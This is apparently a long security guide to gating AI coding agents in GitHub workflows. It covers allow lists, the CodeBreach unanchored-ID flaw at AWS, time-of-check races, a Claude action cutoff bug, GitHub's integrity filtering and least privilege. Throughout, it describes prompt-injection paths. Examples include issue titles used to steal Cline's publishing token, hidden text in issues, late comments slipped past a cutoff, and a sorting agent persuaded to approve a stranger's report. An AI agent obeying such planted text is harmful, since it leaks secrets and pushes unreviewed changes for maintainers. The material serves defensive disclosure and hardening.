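Installation is still a weaker condition than the write access that both actions require of people. An App has separate permissions for code, issues, pull requests and so on rather than a single role, and some installed Apps can only read. According to GitHub, only the App's permissions determine whether a request made with an installation token succeeds, so they are the right measure of what the App could do without the agent's help. If the agent can push code, a strict gate would admit only Apps that have permission to write to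 the repository's contents.

This doesn't solve microsasa's problem, because github-actions[bot] is the actor no matter who started the first workflow. microsasa suggests basing trust on the first workflow. That works if only maintainers can start it, but if outsiders can too, the second workflow also has to check who started it.

### Opening the Claude action to everyone

Maintainers who want their agent to sort strangers' issues as they arrive have to let strangers start it. In the Claude action, they do this with `allowed_non_write_users`. Anthropic marks the setting as risky in its documentation and reserves it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as a labeller that can write only to issues.

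The setting works only when the workflow supplies its own GitHub token, so the agent doesn't receive the broader token of Anthropic's App. Anthropic says to use the workflow token and never a personal access token. A personal access token stays the same from run to run, so a stranger might recover it piece by piece over many runs.

Despite the warning, Anthropic's official example for sorting issues used the wildcard. A comment beside it correctly explained that the workflow needed the setting to let people without write access create issues. RyotaK found that many projects had inherited the risk by copying the example. Anthropic's claude-code repository also used the setting.

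RyotaK reported this on 17 January and argues against the setting even within Anthropic's recommended limits. One reason is that permission to write to issues also allows editing other people's. An outsider who gained that permission could change a maintainer's issue before another agent read it, and the issue would still pass the second agent's gate because its author is trusted. Another is that the run needs a key for the model, which is worth stealing. The action also used to publish a summary of each run on a public page, so an agent that a stranger had misled could disclose information without any special permission.

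Anthropic addressed several of these points. It turned the public summary off by default, restricted a command that could send data elsewhere, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run was triggered. It also began removing secrets from the environment of programs the agent starts. RyotaK still advises against the setting, arguing that Claude Code's permission system is not robust enough for untrusted text. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker bypass that system and run commands.

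Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) independently supports this view. Microsoft's researchers opened a test workflow to users without write access, because doing so automatically turns on the removal of secrets. They found that this protection covered commands run by the agent but not its file-reading tool, which could still reach the model key. Anthropic fixed the gap on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it, in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, the program that the action runs. Claude Code and the action have separate version numbers, so a reviewer should check both.

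Attackers have also exploited this kind of configuration. In February 2026, somebody used an issue title to manipulate the Claude-based issue sorter at the coding agent project Cline. According to The Hacker News, this led to the theft of a publishing token and the release of an unauthorised version of Cline, which was available for about eight hours. That version installed another AI agent that was not malicious, but the attacker could have published malware in the same way.

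The Hacker News is less strict than RyotaK and advises keeping such a workflow but giving it no secrets beyond the model key and the workflow token. That may be acceptable for a labeller whose key has a low spending limit and whose token can do little harm. RyotaK's advice is more convincing for an agent with more tools or credentials, because people testing the protections for weaknesses have repeatedly defeated them.

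Opening the agent to everyone can be expensive even if nobody steals anything. OpenAI warns projects that set `allow-users` to the wildcard that strangers may use the agent for their own work at the project's expense. A sudden rush of issues unrelated to the project is a likely sign of this.

### Actions that leave the gate to the workflow author

Of the actions that Wiz reviewed, only the Claude and Codex actions check who is starting them. Google's run-gemini-cli, GitHub's ai-inference, Anthropic's claude-code-security-review and review tools from Qodo and CodeRabbit leave this check to the author of the workflow. Anthropic also offers claude-code-base-action, a simpler component that runs Claude Code without checking who started it. A maintainer who replaces the main Claude action with the base action removes the check, perhaps without realising it.

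Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, for example, has an author-written gate in its *gemini dispatch*. A pull request can start the Gemini agent only if it doesn't come from a fork. A comment can start it only if the commenter addresses the agent and is an owner, member or collaborator.

Each workflow needs its own authorisation check, and it is easy to miss one. DevVaibhav07 (2026), in *security: add authorization checks to CI workflows*, found that google/adk-python, Google's toolkit for building agents, had this check in one workflow but not in three others that ran agents with access to secrets. DevVaibhav07 confirmed the problem in two of the three by opening an issue and a discussion from an outside account, and proposed adding the missing checks. The proposal leaves the issue sorter's scheduled runs unchanged, so if those runs read the same issues, an outsider's text would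 still reach the agent.

Examples from an action's maker can spread the omission to many repositories. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a Gemini issue sorter that anyone could start by opening an issue. Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, found it in gemini-cli, the repository of Google's coding agent, and in at least eight other Google repositories. Pillar traced the design's wider use to Google's own templates and best-practice page. It gave the flaw the maximum severity of 10, which reflects a bypass Lisichkin found inside Gemini CLI. An outsider who exploited it could have gone on to take control of the gemini-cli repository.

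Google disabled the workflow in several repositories and released a fixed version of the action, 0.1.22, on 24 April 2026. The action now enforces the maintainers' list of permitted tools even when the agent runs without asking for approval, which earlier versions did not. This limits what a stranger can make the agent do, but the workflow's author still has to decide who may start the agent.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to workflow authors. Wiz itself describes the lack of a built-in gate as a design choice, not a bug. The maker of an action can't know every relationship that matters to a project. For example, roryabraham (2026), in *[No QA] Migrate Codex reviewer to GitHub Action*, describes a rule at the software company Expensify that admits organisation members, collaborators, a recognised group of contributors, and anyone assigned to an issue linked to the pull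 request. Someone who qualifies may not have write access, and the Codex action would refuse that person by default, so the project has to relax the built-in check and rely on its own. A condition in the workflow can also stop a job before it starts, so the run never receives the secrets.

Wiz nevertheless recommends that makers build in a check for write access, document what their actions require and log a warning when a project chooses dangerous settings. A built-in check protects maintainers who have not considered the problem. It is also easier to repair, because one new release can fix every project that follows the action's updates, whereas adk-python needed a change to each workflow. But a mistake in a built-in check affects all of those projects at once, as the [bot] exception did.

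The evidence favours using two checks, one in the action that refuses accounts without write access by default, and one in the workflow that is suited to the project. In RyotaK's case, a workflow condition that admitted only owners, members and collaborators would have refused an outsider's App even though the Claude action approved it. GitHub Agentic Workflows supports this combination. By default, it admits only people with the write, maintain or admin role, and workflow authors can also exclude particular roles, bots or types of contributor, or require a person to approve the run.

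## Matching an identity against an allow list

A gate that admits particular people or bots checks the account GitHub reports against a list the maintainers wrote. This is safe only if each identifier on the list refers to a single account, never comes to refer to a different one, and cannot be registered by anyone else. The gate must also compare the whole identifier, because a partial match could admit somebody else.

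How the gate makes the comparison is up to whoever writes it. The other conditions depend on the kind of identifier the maintainers choose.

| Identifier | Unique? | Permanent? | Can someone else take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | No | No | Yes, at any time |
| Account name | Yes, at any given moment | No | Yes, once its holder gives it up |
| App name | Yes, at any given moment | No | Yes, if nobody holds it |
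| Numeric account ID | Yes | Yes | No |

A display name is free text on a profile, and any number of accounts can use the same one. GitHub advises App developers never to identify a user by username, organisation name or email address, and to use the numeric `id` instead, which never changes or points to a different user. The advice is meant for Apps that have to recognise returning users, but an allow list also has to match the same user each time.

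### Names that someone else can claim

Maintainers using the Claude or Codex action can list the usernames of outsiders who are allowed to start the agent. When someone changes their GitHub username, anyone can claim the old one, according to GitHub's *Username changes*. If a listed contributor changes username, the agent stops responding to them, and the maintainers may add the new name at their request without deleting the old one. Whoever claims the old name can then start the agent.

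The default check for write access doesn't have this weakness. GitHub attaches a role to the account itself, so the new holder of an old name has no role. GitHub also shows an error in CODEOWNERS, the file that lists who is responsible for which parts of a project, if a listed user doesn't exist or lacks write access. It treats a list of names in a workflow as plain text, so maintainers get no such warning about outdated names there.

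App names have a similar problem. GitHub requires each App's name to be unique across GitHub, and an App can't share a name with an existing account unless the same owner holds both. These rules protect only names already in use. If a project's allow list contains a name that nobody has registered, an outsider can create an App with that name and the gate will accept the App's bot account. Wiz calls these cases "Dangling GitHub Apps". RyotaK found that the App doesn't need to be installed on the project.

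A listed name might be free because of a spelling mistake, or because the team planned an internal App and never registered it. Deleting or renaming an App may also free its name. GitHub reserves some names, so not every unused one is available. Wiz infers the problem from the action's code and describes no attack that used it. The simplest precaution is to look up every bot on the list and remove any name that doesn't lead to the expected App. The installation check in GitHub Agentic Workflows would also refuse an outsider's App.

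No one seems to have counted abandoned names in agents' allow lists, but there are figures for a similar list. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure let a company write a rule that trusts workflows from a named GitHub repository. The workflow shows where it is running with an OIDC token, a signed statement from GitHub that the provider exchanges for temporary credentials. *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) examined such rules in the cloud environments that the security company Astrix monitors. Of the GitHub account and organisation names that the rules trusted, 14 per cent in AWS and 24 per cent in Azure were unregistered. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted each deleted name.

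The figures cover Astrix's customers, and a cloud rule is probably easier to forget than a list in a workflow file that people edit regularly. Still, the figures suggest that teams often leave a name in a trust rule after its owner has given it up.

### Adding an ID to a name

GitHub (2026) addressed the problem in OIDC tokens by adding permanent IDs for the owner and the repository. The part of the token that most cloud rules check now begins with something like `repo:octocat@123456/my-repo@456789` instead of `repo:octocat/my-repo`. The new form is the default for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Others keep the old form unless their owners opt in.

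The change also protects many cloud rules that nobody has updated. An outsider who claims an abandoned name and creates a repository under it now gets a token containing the outsider's own ID, so a rule written for the old form won't match it. The change helps less if the outsider created the repository before the deadline.

GitHub's first version of the new form, in April 2026, put a hyphen between the name and the ID, but organisation names can also contain hyphens. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes how anyone could have registered an organisation whose name was another organisation's name, a hyphen and that organisation's ID. In the old form, this organisation's tokens would have looked exactly like the other organisation's tokens in the new form, so a cloud provider comparing the full text would have matched them.

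GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day, roughly an hour after BoostSecurity reported the flaw. BoostSecurity found no evidence that anyone had used it. When GitHub reintroduced the feature, it used the @ sign as the separator, which names can't contain. Combined identifiers in general need a separator that none of their parts can contain.

Comparing the ID on its own is safer still. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, accepts OIDC tokens from projects that publish through GitHub. It checks the owner's numeric ID, so the hyphen made no difference to it. According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, this check is meant to stop someone who re-registers a deleted account from inheriting its trust.

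### CodeBreach and the missing anchors

Even a numeric ID offers no protection if the gate compares only part of it. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published in January 2026, describes such a gate at AWS, which strangers could pass.

CodeBuild is an AWS service that builds and tests a project's code in response to events in its GitHub repository, much as GitHub Actions does. A build triggered by a pull request usually runs the contributor's code, and by default the build machine has a GitHub credential in its memory. Maintainers can restrict who may start a build by using a filter called ACTOR_ID, which checks the numeric ID of the event's sender.

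CodeBuild projects can have a public page that shows their settings, and Wiz used these pages to examine AWS's own filters. It found four active repositories that ran builds on pull requests:

- `aws-sdk-js-v3`, the toolkit that JavaScript programs use to call AWS
- `aws-lc`, a general-purpose cryptographic library
- `amazon-corretto-crypto-provider`, a cryptographic component for Java
- `open-data-registry`, a catalogue of public datasets

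All four used ACTOR_ID to admit only approved maintainers. The setting looked like a list of IDs but was a regular expression, a pattern that describes what text to look for. In a regular expression, a vertical bar means "or", and two characters called anchors mark the start (^) and end ($) of the text. The filter had no anchors, so it accepted any ID that contained an approved one.

GitHub assigns account IDs in order. Many accounts from 2008 have five-digit IDs and recent accounts have nine-digit ones, so the IDs of long-standing maintainers regularly appear inside those of new accounts. There are 1,000,000 possible six-digit endings, and Wiz estimated that GitHub creates about 200,000 IDs a day, so each ending recurs about every five days.

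| Digits in the approved ID | New IDs before the ending recurs | Days at 200,000 IDs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 50 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 500 |

The approved IDs in the four repositories had six or seven digits. The table gives the longest wait for a single approved ID. The wait can be shorter because the number can also appear at the start or in the middle of a longer ID, and a list of several IDs gives more chances of a match. The weakness is greatest for the oldest accounts, which have the shortest IDs and which a project may well trust most. A list of only recent, nine-digit IDs would contain the same mistake but would be safe until GitHub reached ten digits, so testing with new accounts might not reveal the problem.

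An outsider can predict roughly when GitHub will assign a particular ID, but can't choose one. Wiz registered a batch of GitHub Apps at the right time, and one of the apps' bot accounts received the ID 226755743, which contained the ID of an approved maintainer of the JavaScript toolkit. The filter was meant to recognise a person, but it could not distinguish this bot account from a person's.

### What the credential allowed and how AWS responded

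Wiz opened a pull request from the bot account, and CodeBuild ran the contributed code. The code recovered the project's GitHub credential from the build machine's memory. AWS had strengthened protection of that memory after an earlier attack but missed one process.

The credential was a classic personal access token, a long-lived key that lets its holder act as a particular user. It belonged to `aws-sdk-js-automation`, the account that publishes the toolkit's releases, and that account had full admin rights over the repository. The token had two scopes, or sets of permissions: `repo`, which covers work on repositories, including managing who has access to them, and `admin:repo_hook`, which covers the notifications that repositories send to other services. Wiz used the `repo` scope to make its own account an administrator. It could then have pushed code to the main branch, approved any pull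 request and taken the repository's secrets.

The token also gave admin rights over several related repositories, three of them private. Wiz stopped there and reported the problem on 25 August 2025. It recommends a separate token for each CodeBuild project, with only the permissions that project needs.

Wiz estimates that 66 per cent of cloud environments contain the JavaScript toolkit, which AWS's own web console also uses. An attacker could have added malicious code just before one of the toolkit's weekly releases. Wiz demonstrated control of one repository but released nothing, so the wider damage remained hypothetical. It found the same faulty filter in the other three repositories but didn't exploit it. Exploiting it would have exposed three more accounts, one of them an AWS employee's personal account.

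AWS added the anchors and revoked the token on 27 August, within 48 hours of the report. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that the researchers gained admin permissions and says that no inappropriate code entered any of the repositories. AWS checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake, and concluded from build logs and records of account activity that nobody else had used the flaw. AWS has since added a CodeBuild setting that makes a pull request's build wait for approval.

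AWS attributes the flaw to mistakes in the configuration of individual projects, and says CodeBuild itself was not at fault. The filter did work as documented, but four of AWS's own projects contained the same mistake, which suggests that the setting was easy to misuse. The documentation didn't help much either. In April 2026, three months after the disclosure, the examples in AWS's *GitHub webhook events* anchored branch names but not account IDs.

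The flaw was also CodeBuild's second serious incident in a short time. In July 2025, an attacker had used another misconfigured project to put malicious code into a release of Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant, but a typing error stopped the code from working. InfoQ's *Two Missing Characters* quotes the cloud economist Corey Quinn, who said that everyone else should check their settings because AWS had struggled with its own.

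### Writing the pattern correctly

Adding two anchors to a list of IDs isn't quite enough, because it matters which part of the pattern they apply to. The following patterns are all meant to admit only accounts 111222 and 333444:

```
Wrong:  111222|333444
Wrong:  ^111222|333444$
Right:  ^(111222|333444)$
```

In the second pattern, the caret applies only to the first ID and the dollar sign only to the second, so the pattern accepts anything that starts with 111222 or ends with 333444. The parentheses in the third pattern make both anchors apply to both IDs.

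| Account ID | No anchors | Anchors without brackets | Anchors with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111222 (approved) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 905111222 | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| 111222905 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| 905333444 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

The second pattern could easily pass review because it contains both anchors, and a tester who tried only 905111222 would see the correct result. A proper test adds extra digits before and after every ID on the list.

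Partial matching is less dangerous in a rule that blocks accounts. One of AWS's examples uses an ID without anchors to exclude an account, so at worst the filter also blocks some other people.

### The same mistake in an agent's gate

The CodeBreach flaw matters for AI agents, although it didn't involve one, because their gates make the same kind of comparison and some projects write that comparison themselves. An outsider who gets past the gate may not need to run any code, since the text of an issue can be enough to steer the agent.

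In GitHub Actions, the mistake is likely to involve `contains()`, a function that workflow authors often use to check a value against a list. According to GitHub, the function looks for a complete entry if the list is an array, but looks for the value anywhere in the text if the list is a single string.

```
Wrong:  contains('sam-lee build-helper', github.actor)
Right:  contains(fromJSON('["sam-lee", "build-helper"]'), github.actor)
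```

The wrong version also admits accounts called "sam", "lee" or "helper". An outsider can therefore get in with a shorter identifier than the approved one, whereas the CodeBuild error required them to wait for a longer one. A list of several names contains many such fragments, and some are probably account names already. The right version uses `fromJSON` to turn the text into an array, so only the two complete names pass.

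An allow list written as a single string can also admit everyone if the field being checked is missing, because GitHub replaces the missing field with an empty string, which every string contains. For example, a condition might look for a comment author's association in the string "OWNER MEMBER COLLABORATOR". If a maintainer later lets new issues start the same workflow, there is no comment to check, and the condition passes for anyone who opens an issue. If the allow list is an array, the empty value matches no entry and the job doesn't run.

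zizmor detects this use of `contains()` in workflow files. Its documentation illustrates the problem with branch names, but zizmor also includes `github.actor` and `github.triggering_actor` among the values that users can influence, so it covers lists of accounts too. It suggests either an array or a separate equality test for each permitted value. `contains()` and GitHub's equality test both ignore capital letters, which does no harm here because GitHub doesn't allow two account names that differ only in that way.

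The `[bot]` exception in the Claude action was a partial comparison as well, since it looked only at the end of the name.

### Putting IDs on the list

The Claude and Codex actions list bots and users by name. A project can check numeric IDs in its own condition before the agent starts, because GitHub's event data includes the sender's ID as well as the name. For a bot, the project needs to list the ID of the bot account, which differs from the App's own ID.

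The main drawback of numeric IDs is that a reviewer who sees 111222 in a workflow can't tell whose account it is. Wiz began its search because it suspected that lists of these IDs were too cumbersome for teams to maintain correctly. A comment with the account's name beside each number makes the list easier to review, as long as the gate checks only the number.

An ID also still matches after its owner has left the project. Looking up a maintainer's current role avoids this, because the role disappears when an administrator removes the person's access. A list of IDs is more useful for the few bots and outside contributors who have no suitable role to look up, but somebody has to remove entries the project no longer needs.

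A workflow has to check the pull request's author, whether it identifies accounts by name or by ID. Switching to IDs doesn't help if the workflow checks the account that triggered the event, because when an outsider gets Dependabot to update a prepared pull request, the event carries Dependabot's genuine ID.

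## Tying the permission to the content the agent reads

Even if an identity check lets only maintainers trigger an agent, hostile text can still reach it, because the agent also reads what other people wrote in the thread. When a maintainer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, how far that request counts as approval of the report and the comments below it depends on how carefully the maintainer read them.

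Careful reading can also miss text that the agent receives, because GitHub displays a formatted page while the agent gets the source, which can contain HTML comments and invisible characters. The Claude action removes these before it builds the prompt. Anthropic warns that people may find new ways to hide text, and advises maintainers to review the raw version of anything an outside contributor wrote.

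The text may also change after the maintainer has read it. Authors can edit their issues and comments at any time, and other people can add comments while the job waits for a runner. An action that fetches the thread when the job starts gets the newer version. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

To prevent this, the event that passes the gate should also determine which content the run may read. If a maintainer approves a run at 10:01, the agent should get the thread as it stood at 10:01, even if the job starts several minutes later.

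### When code changes after approval

This rule is easiest to apply to code, because Git gives every commit a hash, an identifier calculated from its contents. A flaw in dependabot-core, the repository for Dependabot's code, shows what can happen when a workflow doesn't compare hashes. The maintainers used this workflow to build container images (packaged, ready-to-run software) from pull requests they wanted to test. A maintainer started it manually by entering the pull request's number. One job confirmed that the pull request had an approving review. A second job, which had a token that could publish the images, then fetched the code and built them.

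The second job fetched the latest code, which might not be the code the reviewer had approved. The repository cancelled an approval whenever the pull request changed, but the cancellation came too late if the first job had already finished its check. In one run from December 2024, about 19 seconds passed between the check and the fetch. Any code an outsider added in that interval would have run without review. Users downloaded images from that run about 35,000 times. Dependabot runs such images on its customers' repositories, so a malicious one could have copied private source code.

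GitHub received a report of the flaw on 1 January 2025 and fixed it two days later. The first job now records the hash of the latest commit along with the approval, and the second job stops if the code it fetched has a different hash. The first job gets the approval and the hash in a single request, since two requests would leave another short gap between them.

GitHub describes a similar mistake in its help pages for CodeQL, its code scanner. In the example, a workflow tests a stranger's code only if the pull request has a "safe to test" label. The workflow also runs whenever the pull request changes, so a label that a maintainer gave to reviewed code carries over to unreviewed code. It also fetches the branch by name, and the branch can change between the labelling and the fetch. A safer workflow would run only when somebody applies the label and fetch the commit by its hash.

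Neither case involved an AI agent, but an agent that reviews or repairs pull requests faces the same race. Checking the hash protects the code the agent reads, but not the pull request's title, description or comments, which aren't part of any commit.

### The time cutoff in the Claude action

A discussion has no single hash to compare. GitHub stores each comment separately, and its author can edit it later. The Claude action compares times instead. According to the change notes in *Claude Code Action*, by version 1.0.3 the action took the trigger time from GitHub's record of the event and left out comments and reviews written or edited after that time.

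If someone edits a comment after a maintainer calls the agent, the action omits the whole comment instead of restoring the earlier wording. A contributor who corrects a spelling mistake at that point may therefore remove a useful comment from the run. This trade-off is reasonable because the agent can usually cope better with a missing comment than with an unapproved one.

The first version of the cutoff did not cover the issue's own text. Anthropic extended it to edited issues after RyotaK reported the danger.

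The change notes also list only tag mode and a review mode. The issue sorter that RyotaK examined ran in agent mode, where the prompt told the agent to fetch the issue with its own tool. A cutoff that the action applies while it assembles the prompt can't cover text that the agent fetches afterwards. A reviewer should therefore check which tools let the agent read live issues and comments.

The phrase "graceful degradation" in the notes probably means that the action continues without filtering if it can't find a trigger time. This keeps older workflows running, but a missing time then removes the protection without anyone noticing. For an agent that can change code, stopping the run would be safer.

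### How a later event moved the cutoff

The cutoff works only if it uses the time of the event that passed the gate. In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt AI reported that version 1.0.185 of the Claude action could use the time of a different event. The flaw affected runs that start when somebody labels an issue, a common way for a maintainer to approve work on a stranger's report.

Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the action correctly checked the permissions of the account that had started the run. But it looked up the time of the label event in the issue's live history, where it could pick a later event by somebody without write access. A person with only the triage role still couldn't start the agent, but could affect which comments a maintainer's run accepted.

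In CodeAnt's test, the maintainer's event came at 10:01 and the triage user's comment at 10:02, so the action should have left the comment out. The lookup instead returned 10:03, the time of a later event by the triage user. The comment then appeared to be older than the approval, and the action included it in the prompt. CodeAnt compared this result with several controls:

| Situation | Did the agent run? | Late comment |
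|---|---|---|
| The triage user tries to start the agent | No | Not read |
| The history holds only the maintainer's event | Yes | Left out |
| The history also holds an unrelated later event | Yes | Left out |
| The action takes its time from the triage user's event | Yes | Included |
| The lookup accepts only events by the maintainer | Yes | Left out |

CodeAnt ran the action's own code against simulated replies from GitHub three times per case and got the same results each time. It then gave the agent a task, written by the maintainer, to copy a value from the discussion into a file and push the change. When the late comment got through, the agent pushed the triage user's value.

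That comment contained only a value and no instructions. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the agent did exactly what the maintainer had asked. However, the harm depended on a task that draws on the comments, a workflow that starts from a label and can write to the repository, a person with the triage role, and good timing. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 on the CVSS v4.0 scale, which is high but not critical.

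CodeAnt reported the flaw on 5 August and Anthropic confirmed it on 13 August, but by 24 August Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, CodeAnt's second account of the flaw, lists change 1592 to the action among its references. That change derives trigger times for issue and pull request events. This could describe either the faulty lookup or a repair, so a maintainer should not treat the change as the fix unless Anthropic says it is.

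Until then, the simplest defence is to start the agent with a maintainer's comment instead of a label. GitHub's record of a comment event includes the comment's author and time, so the action doesn't need to search the history. A project that keeps the label should check who has the triage role, because anyone with that role can change labels. Jha also advises maintainers to review whatever such a run produces before another workflow builds or deploys it.

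The lasting fix is for the action to save the original event's details at the permission check and keep them until the agent finishes. If it has to look the event up, it should accept only events by the approved account, ignore anything that happened after GitHub delivered the original event, and stop if more than one event fits. Matching the account alone is not enough, because the same maintainer may label an issue twice.

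### Ranking content by its author

A time cutoff accepts everything older than the approval, whoever wrote it. GitHub Agentic Workflows instead uses integrity filtering, which ranks each item by its author's standing and by whether a maintainer has approved it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the research group didn't rely on scanning for hostile wording because attackers rephrase their text or split it across several fields, and because maintainers have to keep deciding how many harmless comments they are willing to lose.

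The filter has five integrity levels:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from a fork; everything in private repositories; trusted bots and users |
| `unapproved` | Text by people who have contributed before, and by first-time contributors |
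| `none` | Text by people with no earlier connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Text by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

Maintainers set a minimum integrity level with the `min-integrity` setting. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below that level before the model sees it. Because the gateway checks the result of every tool call, it also covers issues and comments that the agent fetches during a run.

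The minimum defaults to `approved` on public repositories. According to GitHub, private repositories have no default minimum. This makes little difference to an agent that reads only private material, which counts as approved anyway. But if an agent in a private repository also reads the company's public issues, the maintainers should set a minimum themselves.

The Claude action has a simpler version of the same idea. Its `include_comments_by_actor` setting limits the agent to comments by listed users, and `exclude_comments_by_actor` leaves out comments by the users it lists. A user on both lists is excluded. These settings are useful for a project with a few known commenters, but they don't let a maintainer approve a single comment by a stranger.

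### The order of exceptions

Maintainers using integrity filtering can also raise or lower the level of particular items. GitHub first works out a base level from the author's association, whether the item has been merged, and whether the repository is private. It then goes through these rules and applies the first one that fits:

1. If the author is a blocked user, the item becomes `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it becomes `none`.
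3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the item becomes at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, it becomes at least `approved`.
5. Otherwise, the item keeps its base level.

Maintainers can also turn on emoji reactions as a way to change an item's level. Once these are on, a thumbs-up from an owner, member or collaborator raises the item to `approved` by default, and a thumbs-down lowers it to `none`. GitHub Next's order of precedence includes reactions, which the rules above omit, but leaves out refusal labels. Both orders put blocking first and rejection ahead of approval.

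An agent whose minimum is `none` can still read an item with a refusal label, because the label lowers the item only to `none`. Blocking the author is the only exception that works at every setting.

Approval labels are weaker than they look, because anyone with the triage role can apply one. GitHub's reference sets a minimum standing for approving with a reaction but not for approving with a label. The label also stays when the author edits the issue, and neither description of the filter mentions withdrawing the approval. As with the "safe to test" label, a stranger could submit a harmless report, wait for approval and then change it.

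### One thread with four authors

Suppose a newcomer opens an issue on a public repository to report a crash. Someone who has contributed before adds steps to reproduce it, and a maintainer asks the agent for a fix. Before the job starts, a collaborator with the triage role adds another comment.

| Text | Author's association | Level | Minimum `unapproved` | Minimum `approved` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
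| Crash report | NONE | `none` | Hidden | Hidden |
| Steps to reproduce | CONTRIBUTOR | `unapproved` | Shown | Hidden |
| Request for a fix | MEMBER | `approved` | Shown | Shown |
| Late comment | COLLABORATOR | `approved` | Shown | Shown |

With the default minimum, the agent sees a request to fix a crash but not the report that describes it. Lowering the minimum to `unapproved` adds the steps to reproduce the crash, but not the report. The maintainer can instead keep the default and add an approval label to the issue, which makes the report visible to the agent. GitHub comments can't have labels, so the maintainer has to approve the comment containing the steps with a thumbs-up.

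The collaborator's late comment passes at both settings, because the COLLABORATOR association doesn't distinguish the triage role from write access. The default minimum would not have stopped it in CodeAnt's test. A correct time cutoff would have excluded it, but would have let the agent read the newcomer's report, which predated the maintainer's request. An agent that can change code needs both the minimum and the cutoff.

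### The read and write rules

Integrity filtering is built on information flow control, a method for tracking where data comes from and where it may go. Every piece of data has two labels, and so does every agent. These have nothing to do with the labels on issues. Each is a set of tags. The secrecy label (S) records which private sources the data came from, and the integrity label (I) records how far the data can be trusted. GitHub Next states two rules, which in set notation are:

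```
Read:   S(item) ⊆ S(agent)     and   I(item) ⊇ I(agent)
Write:  S(target) ⊇ S(agent)   and   I(target) ⊆ I(agent)
```

For reading, I(agent) is the label of the minimum level that the maintainers chose. Suppose that an item gains one tag at each level, so an unapproved comment has the label {unapproved}, an approved one has {unapproved, approved}, and a merged commit has {unapproved, approved, merged}. If the minimum is `approved`, the agent's label is {unapproved, approved}. The agent can read the merged commit, whose label contains both tags, but not the unapproved comment, whose label lacks `approved`.

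The write rule works in the opposite direction. An agent with the label {unapproved} may not write to a target with the label {unapproved, approved}. Otherwise a stranger's text could become trusted just because an agent had repeated it. Secrecy works similarly. An agent that may read a private repository carries that repository's tag, so it may not write to a public issue, which lacks the tag.

GitHub doesn't yet enforce the secrecy part. It records when data comes from a private repository but doesn't stop an agent from posting that data elsewhere, so integrity filtering doesn't protect against leaks between repositories.

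GitHub divides the work between two components. One, called a guard, contains the logic specific to GitHub and assigns the tags. For example, it treats a collaborator's comment as approved. The other compares the sets of tags, and its logic doesn't depend on what the tags mean. GitHub can therefore add another source, such as the task tracker Jira, by writing a new guard without changing the rules.

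### What the filter still trusts

The filter approves or blocks text based on the account that posted it, without checking what the text says. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter approves everything they post from it. The lists of trusted and blocked users identify people by username, so someone else may gain trust by claiming a trusted name, and a blocked user may avoid the block by changing their username.

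The built-in list of trusted bots is a larger concern, because maintainers didn't write it and may not know what is on it. It includes Dependabot and Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Dependabot's pull requests contain release notes written by outsiders, and the filter ranks everything in those pull requests as approved. An agent that reviews package updates would therefore read outsiders' text even at the default minimum.

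GitHub also names github-actions, the workflow token's account, among the recognised bots. If one agent reads a stranger's issue and posts a summary, the next agent may see an approved comment that repeats what the stranger wrote. The write rule is meant to prevent this, but GitHub Next does not explain how an item's integrity carries over from one run to another. It is safer to assume it doesn't, and to keep agents that can change code from reading other agents' summaries of outsiders' text.

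The gateway filters what the agent requests from GitHub, but not files that the workflow has already copied to the runner, such as instruction files in a contributor's branch. GitHub applies the minimum level to requests from steps that run before the agent, but not the lists of blocked and trusted users or the approval and refusal labels. If maintainers block a collaborator whose account has been stolen, an earlier step that collects recent comments into a file could still include comments from that account.

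### Choosing a minimum for a sorting agent

A high minimum is a good choice for an agent that edits code, but it can make an agent that sorts reports useless. Most of those reports come from people with no standing in the project, and the default minimum hides these reports from the agent.

GitHub's example of a sorting agent lowers the minimum to `unapproved`. Under GitHub's own definitions, a person with no earlier connection to the project is at the level `none`, so the agent wouldn't see that person's report, although GitHub says it sees all incoming content, including text by untrusted users. Many people who report a bug for the first time are probably at this level. A project that wants every report sorted has to set the minimum to `none`.

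When set to `none`, the filter removes only blocked users' text, so the project's safety depends on limiting what the agent can do. GitHub recommends `none` for tasks such as spam detection, provided that someone reviews the agent's output before it is applied. Many projects may let the agent add an ordinary label without review because the change is small.

Maintainers who are unsure can start with `approved` and check the logs, which record the author and association of every item the filter removes. They can also use the logs to find items it removed wrongly, such as those from a maintainer whom GitHub reports as a contributor because their membership is private.

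A project can also use two agents with different minimums. The first reads every report and only sorts them, and the second edits code and reads only what a maintainer has approved. The first agent must not be able to apply the approval label. Otherwise, a stranger may persuade it to approve their own report, which the second agent will then treat as trusted.

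## Limiting what the agent's credentials can do

Maintainers can tell a sorting agent never to apply the approval label, but a stranger may trick it into ignoring that instruction. The limits on the agent's credentials still hold, because GitHub checks each request against the token's permissions regardless of what the agent has read.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. For an agent in a pipeline, maintainers have to apply it to five things:

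- the operations a credential allows, such as reading code or editing issues
- the repositories it works in
- how long it works
- which step of the run holds it
- where the agent can publish what it has read

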